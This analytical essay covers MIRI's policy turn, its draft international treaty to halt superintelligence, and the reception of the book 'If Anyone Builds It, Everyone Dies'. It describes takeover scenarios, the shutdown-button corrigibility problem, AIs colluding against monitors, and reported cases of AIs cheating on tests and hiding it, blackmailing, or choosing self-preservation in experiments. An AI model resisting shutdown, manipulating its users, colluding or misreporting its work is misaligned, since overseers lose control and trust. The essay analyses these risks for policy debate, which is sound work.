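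One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update. The dissenter agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was best at research and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. The dissenter also expected more from persuading decision makers at the AI companies and building agreement among scientists than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, governments have not agreed to halt anything, so the dissenter was right to be cautious about regulation. But more research at MIRI would not necessarily have achieved more, since its large research push had failed by 2020.

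### From the off switch to a draft treaty

By May 2025 the off switch had gone from MIRI's fallback to its preferred plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Governments could regulate lightly, as they do today. They could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The United States could race ahead and use its AI to take control of AI development everywhere. Or countries could build an off switch together and then halt. The team favoured the last of these and judged that the other three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The American project it rejected resembles the pivotal act of 2022, which Yudkowsky had once seen as the only way out, in that one party builds advanced AI first and stops the rest.

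The book's policy chapter is titled "Shut It Down", which repeats the last words of the TIME article. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a legal limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Anyone with more would have to accept international monitoring of the kind countries use for nuclear material. They also keep the article's proposal for airstrikes, writing that countries must be ready to bomb an unregistered datacenter even at the risk of nuclear war, because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons can.

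When the book came out, MIRI published an annotated draft treaty on its website. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team released a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Its stated purpose is to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. This is milder than Yudkowsky's proposal in the TIME article to shut down every large cluster.

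The draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition of countries. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring for runs above 10²². GPT-4 probably took about twenty times the banned amount, so the limit is much stricter than the one in the six-month letter. Owners must register any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running at full speed would need about

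10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the banned amount. Someone who wanted to break the limit quickly would therefore need a cluster large enough for inspectors to look for.

The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. Yudkowsky had not asked for this in 2023, when he proposed lowering the cap on computing power as algorithms improved. A research ban addresses better algorithms directly, but it is harder to check than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that even telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is difficult. On enforcement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the signatories to a defensive military coalition, with force as the last resort.

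### MIRI's position in 2026

MIRI has not softened its demand since then. In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the four responses again named the off switch, probably followed by a long halt, as the only acceptable one. In May, MIRI (2026) opened a summary of the draft agreement with a slightly milder form of the thesis: if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". MIRI also published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, urging the American government to lead in arranging a global halt. Soares was no more optimistic than before. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he saw a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

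Meanwhile, the AI industry moved some way towards supporting an off switch. In June, Anthropic endorsed having the option to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, and MIRI urged its readers to ask their representatives for a halt while the statement was in the news. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI progress. These tools would do much of what MIRI wanted from an off switch in 2024, but the signatories did not call for their use yet.

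According to Axios' *First look* (2026), another group proposed something in between, with the United States and China agreeing on a "verified slowdown" in which several companies would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If the thesis is true, methods and understanding would have to improve a great deal during the slowdown for it to help, and MIRI doubts that a decade is enough.

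That autumn Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, wrote a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI. He began by noting that MIRI had been warning of extinction for over two decades, and that policymakers had learned of the danger only recently. In a newsletter from the same period, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the calls for a slowdown, a series of incidents with rogue AIs, and the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. In a separate memo, MIRI warned that AI agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so nobody could easily shut one down. Governments would therefore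 have to use the off switch before anyone built such an agent.

### Whether other countries would stop

When the employees published their request, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The question is harder for MIRI, which wants a halt rather than a slower pace, and it is essentially Yudkowsky's own argument from point 4.

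MIRI first answers that it is not asking American companies to stop alone. China would be a founding member of the agreement and would submit to the same inspections. In a memo last updated in October 2026, MIRI collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures as evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI, though being willing to discuss governance is much less than being willing to stop. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has also written separate replies to the objections that members would cheat in secret and that countries outside the agreement would carry on. MIRI can fairly say that point 4 overstated how widespread the hardware is. GPUs may be everywhere, but one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a cluster of tens of thousands of them is hard to hide.

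This is a good answer for the next few years, but a weaker one over decades. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting the computing power needed to match an existing model might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, a year later a training run just under the draft's limit could do what takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations today, about three times what GPT-4 probably used. The halt would then depend more and more on the ban on research, which is the hardest part to verify. Yet Soares's proposal needs a long halt, because nobody knows how to make people much smarter quickly. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), by a reader who strongly supports building the off switch, disagrees with MIRI about a long halt.

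The writer Scott Alexander is more concerned about what happens if governments never agree. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports working for a global pause but wants a backup, in which the more careful AI companies stay ahead of the others and use their lead to work on alignment at the last moment. He recalls that most people in AI safety expected to need something like this until about 2023, and complains that some now want careful companies to stop on their own, with no plan for what happens if their rivals continue. His backup is fairly close to Yudkowsky's 2022 position that somebody had to get to a powerful AI first and align it. MIRI now considers any path without a halt unacceptably dangerous. Alexander also calls his backup dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if the world fails to agree on a pause in time.

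## What changed for a general audience

In May 2024, as a follow-up to its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) published a plan for presenting its case to people who had never read Yudkowsky's essays. The plan included "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the complications a popular book would have to leave out. The book and its website appeared sixteen months later.

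### The plan of May 2024

MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers, who could pass the laws it was asking for, and their staff. It doubted that all of them could judge the arguments themselves, so it also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. It wanted the general public to listen too, because elected politicians try to please voters. It planned to write mostly introductory material for these readers. MIRI also planned to keep arguing with technical people, who it thought were the only ones able to hold it to a high standard, but it did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts.

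MIRI's communications manager gave three reasons for ignoring several people's advice to be more diplomatic. Other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Audiences notice when someone is trying to manipulate them. Most importantly, MIRI was asking for a worldwide shutdown, and it thought governments would agree to one only if officials understood that they and their children would otherwise die. It feared that a milder message would lead to the usual compromise legislation. MIRI accepted that bluntness might get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

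The plan did not involve making Yudkowsky more famous. His time and energy were already limited, and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

### Four versions of the case

The 2022 list has 43 numbered points, plus three preliminary ones numbered −3 to −1. Yudkowsky called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and published it because he had repeatedly failed to write something better. The last seven points are mostly about other researchers and himself. For example, he doubted that paying famous scientists $5 million each would produce good alignment work, and he took it as a bad sign that after twenty-one years he was still the one writing such a list.

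MIRI's website has a revised edition of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", last updated in May 2025. A new introduction explains orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which treats people as a source of atoms. The first 36 points are nearly unchanged, and a few unnumbered paragraphs replace the last seven. The revision omits Yudkowsky's remarks about his health and his lack of successors. A newcomer can follow the introduction, but point 10 still opens with technical language about "lethally dangerous cognitions" and assigning losses.

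Bensinger and his colleagues wrote *The Problem*, which takes about 39 minutes to read, independently of the book. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, that building such a machine would be lethally dangerous, and that a strong enough policy response can prevent the catastrophe. The last claim has no counterpart in the 2022 list. *The Problem* also relies more on facts and authorities that an outsider can check. It notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and it quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who has put the existential risk at more than 50%.

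The book is much longer than any of these. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (So8res, 2025), Soares described it as a concise book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. Its three parts are the argument, a story in which an AI kills everyone, and a call for governments to act. Many chapters open with a parable, such as one in which two aliens look down at Earth and discuss its inhabitants. In a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the book by far the clearest and most accessible presentation of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He gave Soares much of the credit for softening Yudkowsky's brusque style.

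The argument about the first critical try shows how the wording changed. In point 3, Yudkowsky wrote that "unaligned operation at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody on Earth". He then listed five kinds of dangerous AI, including one that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The book distinguishes only "Before" from "After". In the "After" period, he and Soares write, the AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". This is easy to understand, but it makes it sound as if an AI becomes dangerous by crossing a single threshold at a single moment.

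In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to that line. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but cannot take over the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems while AIs are in this middle range. The five cases in point 3 at least allow for an AI that becomes dangerous at hacking before biology, but they do not refute the objection.

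### How the AI wins

In point 2 Yudkowsky described one way a superintelligence could kill everyone. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced machinery, which builds artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and air. These spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, because he expected a real superintelligence to find something at least as effective. The example is meant to show that an AI with an internet connection would not need an army or willing human helpers. He noted that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do so.

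The version in TIME is only a few sentences long. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an alien civilisation, at first confined to computers, that thinks millions of times faster than people. He kept the laboratories that make proteins from emailed DNA sequences, which an AI could use to build artificial life or go straight to molecular manufacturing. He left out the bacteria and the timer because he only needed to show that an AI would not have to stay inside computers.

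The book devotes one of its three parts to an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written to accompany a video version, describes some of the plot. Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems, and Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words. Later, a global pandemic comes in several waves. Sable also copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories, and only near the end invents self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the Earth.

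MIRI's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. In a faster story, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have skipped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. They also made Galvanic fairly careful, which MIRI says was to give Sable a challenge. The story thus does without a runaway acceleration, and it is meant to show that an AI could win even if its makers took some precautions.

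Aaronson suspected that there must be practical bottlenecks to machines that could consume the Earth's surface in hours or days. This objection is stronger against point 2, which depends entirely on such technology, than against the story, where Sable has its factories before it invents the machines. Scott Alexander thought the story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Raemon, who writes on the web forum LessWrong, replied that Sable often has several possible next steps, so ruling out some of them would not stop it. That strengthens the story, but Yudkowsky and Soares still chose what Galvanic would notice and when, so the story cannot show how often a real Sable would get caught, even if it can make an AI victory easier to imagine.

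### What the book left to the website

MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* says that the book stands on its own and covers "the entire core argument", with background and answers to further questions online. But MIRI's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes corrigibility, the subject of points 23 and 24, as one of the "deep obstacles" to alignment that the authors "didn't have space to address" in the book.

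In point 24 Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to align a superintelligence. Developers could give it exactly the goals people would want it to have and then let it act without correction, or they could build a corrigible AI, which would let people correct its goals if they were wrong at first. He thought the goals needed for the first approach were far too complicated to get right on the first try. He thought the second approach was less hopeless but still unworkable, because corrigibility conflicts with instrumental convergence. He compared it to training a system to be good at arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555.

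The website describes how MIRI tried to solve a simple version of the problem. Suppose an AI has one score, U₁, for how well it follows its user's instructions and another, U₂, for how cleanly it shuts down. A button is supposed to switch it from maximising U₁ to maximising U₂. But an AI maximising U₁ expects a lower U₁ score if someone presses the button, so it will try to stop them or delete the code that makes the button work.

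An obvious fix is to give the AI one combined score from the start:

V = U₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and V = U₂ if somebody has.

The AI now has no reason to delete the code, but it has a reason to influence the user. If it expects a higher score from shutting down, it will try to get the user to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If it expects a higher score from carrying on, it will try to keep the user away from the button.

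Programmers could adjust the two scores so that the AI expects, say, 10 points either way. If something then goes wrong with its work and it expects only 7 from carrying on, it can gain 3 points by getting itself shut down. According to MIRI, another proposal amounted to making the AI believe that nobody could press the button. Such an AI would arrange for setbacks to make the user press the button, because it would then conclude that setbacks could not happen either.

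MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody found a good solution. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Raemon recalls that an earlier draft of the website gave the intuitions from this work as the real reason MIRI is especially confident that alignment is hard. He thinks the book should have included this explanation. This seems right, since readers who wonder why the authors are so sure would otherwise not learn their main reason.

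The failed workshops are some evidence that there is no simple formula for a corrigible AI, but weaker evidence that nobody could train an AI to accept correction well enough to be useful. MIRI concedes that the world has put far less effort into corrigibility than into string theory. It also says that real AIs will not have scores that programmers can write down, and compares its model to a physics exercise with a frictionless slope.

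In points 34 and 35, Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to be able to read each other's code and make deals that humans could not join. Suppose developers ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check the designs of one that secretly wants staples. The staple AI could commit itself to sharing the universe with the paperclip AI in return for approval, and the paperclip AI could verify the commitment. Twenty superintelligences would therefore probably cooperate against humanity.

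On the website, MIRI's *What if there are lots of different AIs?* makes the simpler argument that a thousand AIs are no help if all of them want strange things. If developers could make one in ten care about people, those AIs might bargain for a tenth of the universe, but nobody can yet do that. This argument is easier to accept because it does not depend on AIs reading each other's code. But it does not by itself rule out using a weaker, more trustworthy AI to watch a stronger one, which is the kind of scheme point 35 was meant to discredit. The story avoids the issue by having only one AI as smart as Sable.

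The book's plan does not include a pivotal act, since MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 13* calls a long global ban "the only real path forward". But the revised edition of the 2022 list keeps points 4 to 7 almost unchanged, though it now calls the pivotal act a "pivotal use". A reader who goes from the book to MIRI's older writing will therefore find that MIRI's website has arguments for two different ways to survive.

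### Reception and influence

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. Aaronson mentions that Yudkowsky and Soares had asked people to preorder it to help make it a bestseller, so its rank partly reflects how well they had mobilised existing supporters. MIRI reported that interviews with the two had received millions of views and that reviewers were often polarised. Endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

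MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's influence with confidence, but saw promising signs. In a fundraising appeal, it reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive and that some members of Congress, whom it did not name, had said the book had affected their thinking.

There is independent evidence that people noticed the book. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, said that "everyone in the AI world" was debating it, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year. There is much less evidence that it changed minds. Aaronson came to support a more cautious government approach to AI, but he credited AI's progress as well as the authors' writing. Other readers saw the same progress, so it is hard to say how much of the growing concern about AI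 is due to the book.

### Parables and evidence

Barnett and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Mechanize, complain that the book uses parables where it should present evidence. Chapter 4, on why an AI would not want what its makers trained it to want, has about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but they found "effectively zero empirical research" to support its main claim. They also call the theory unfalsifiable, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that the mostly friendly behavior of today's AIs reveals little about what those AIs really want. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

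The complaint about evidence is mostly fair. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book does give a real example, in which Anthropic's Claude cheated on programming problems and hid it after a user told it to stop. Aaronson thought the book used real examples to great effect, but Transformer's *Book Review* said it used far too few. More examples are online, including an AI that resorted to blackmail and several that, in an invented scenario, chose to let a person die to save themselves. Barnett and his co-authors answer that this behaviour is all too human and so does not show that AIs have alien desires. But an AI does not need alien desires to be dangerous. As a commenter on a repost of their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish goals could also cause a disaster.

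Another reader argued that the case for some dangers can be logically sound even if those dangers appear only in very capable AIs. That is a good reply to anyone who demands to see a catastrophe before accepting the argument. But it also means that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot treat the absence of a catastrophe as support for their theory, since more optimistic people also expected none so far. Researchers can test parts of the theory on present systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not say in the book which results would count against the theory.

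Transformer's reviewer also disliked the prose, calling it smug and full of tortured sentences. The reviewer thought five pages on nuclear reactors were too many and wanted a better explanation of why a superintelligence would kill people when people let monkeys live. A commenter answered that the authors couldn't cover everything in 233 pages and that the website discusses a similar question about horses. The commenter added that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, so monkeys are not a very comforting example. Aaronson disagreed completely with the reviewer about the style and found the parables charming.

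### Whether the title overstates the case

Some people who share many of MIRI's worries thought the book's title was exaggerated and would damage their credibility. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) argued that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly believe the title, so it is not a dishonest exaggeration, and that many critics disagree with something other than the book's conditional claim. Raemon put the chance that everyone would die at about 60% and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at about 80%.

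On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title is not meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. This is a reasonable way to talk in an emergency, but the book states the thesis without that qualification, and many of its readers will never see the website.

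Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had done nothing dishonest but were far too confident. He read them as claiming a chance of death above 98%, and thought a claim of more than 20% would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same policies. MIRI had in effect answered this in its 2024 communications plan, where it argued that only the full message would persuade governments to do something as drastic as a global shutdown. That is a claim about politics, and MIRI has not shown that a book warning of a one-in-five chance of extinction would have persuaded fewer people.

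Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the phrase "current techniques". He agreed that using roughly today's methods to build a superintelligence directly would be disastrous. But like MacAskill, he expected developers to have help with alignment from earlier AIs by the time they built one, and he accused Yudkowsky and Soares of applying the thesis to this path too without making the case for it. Raemon granted that people could reasonably disagree about how different the methods would have to be, and said he would add this to his post.
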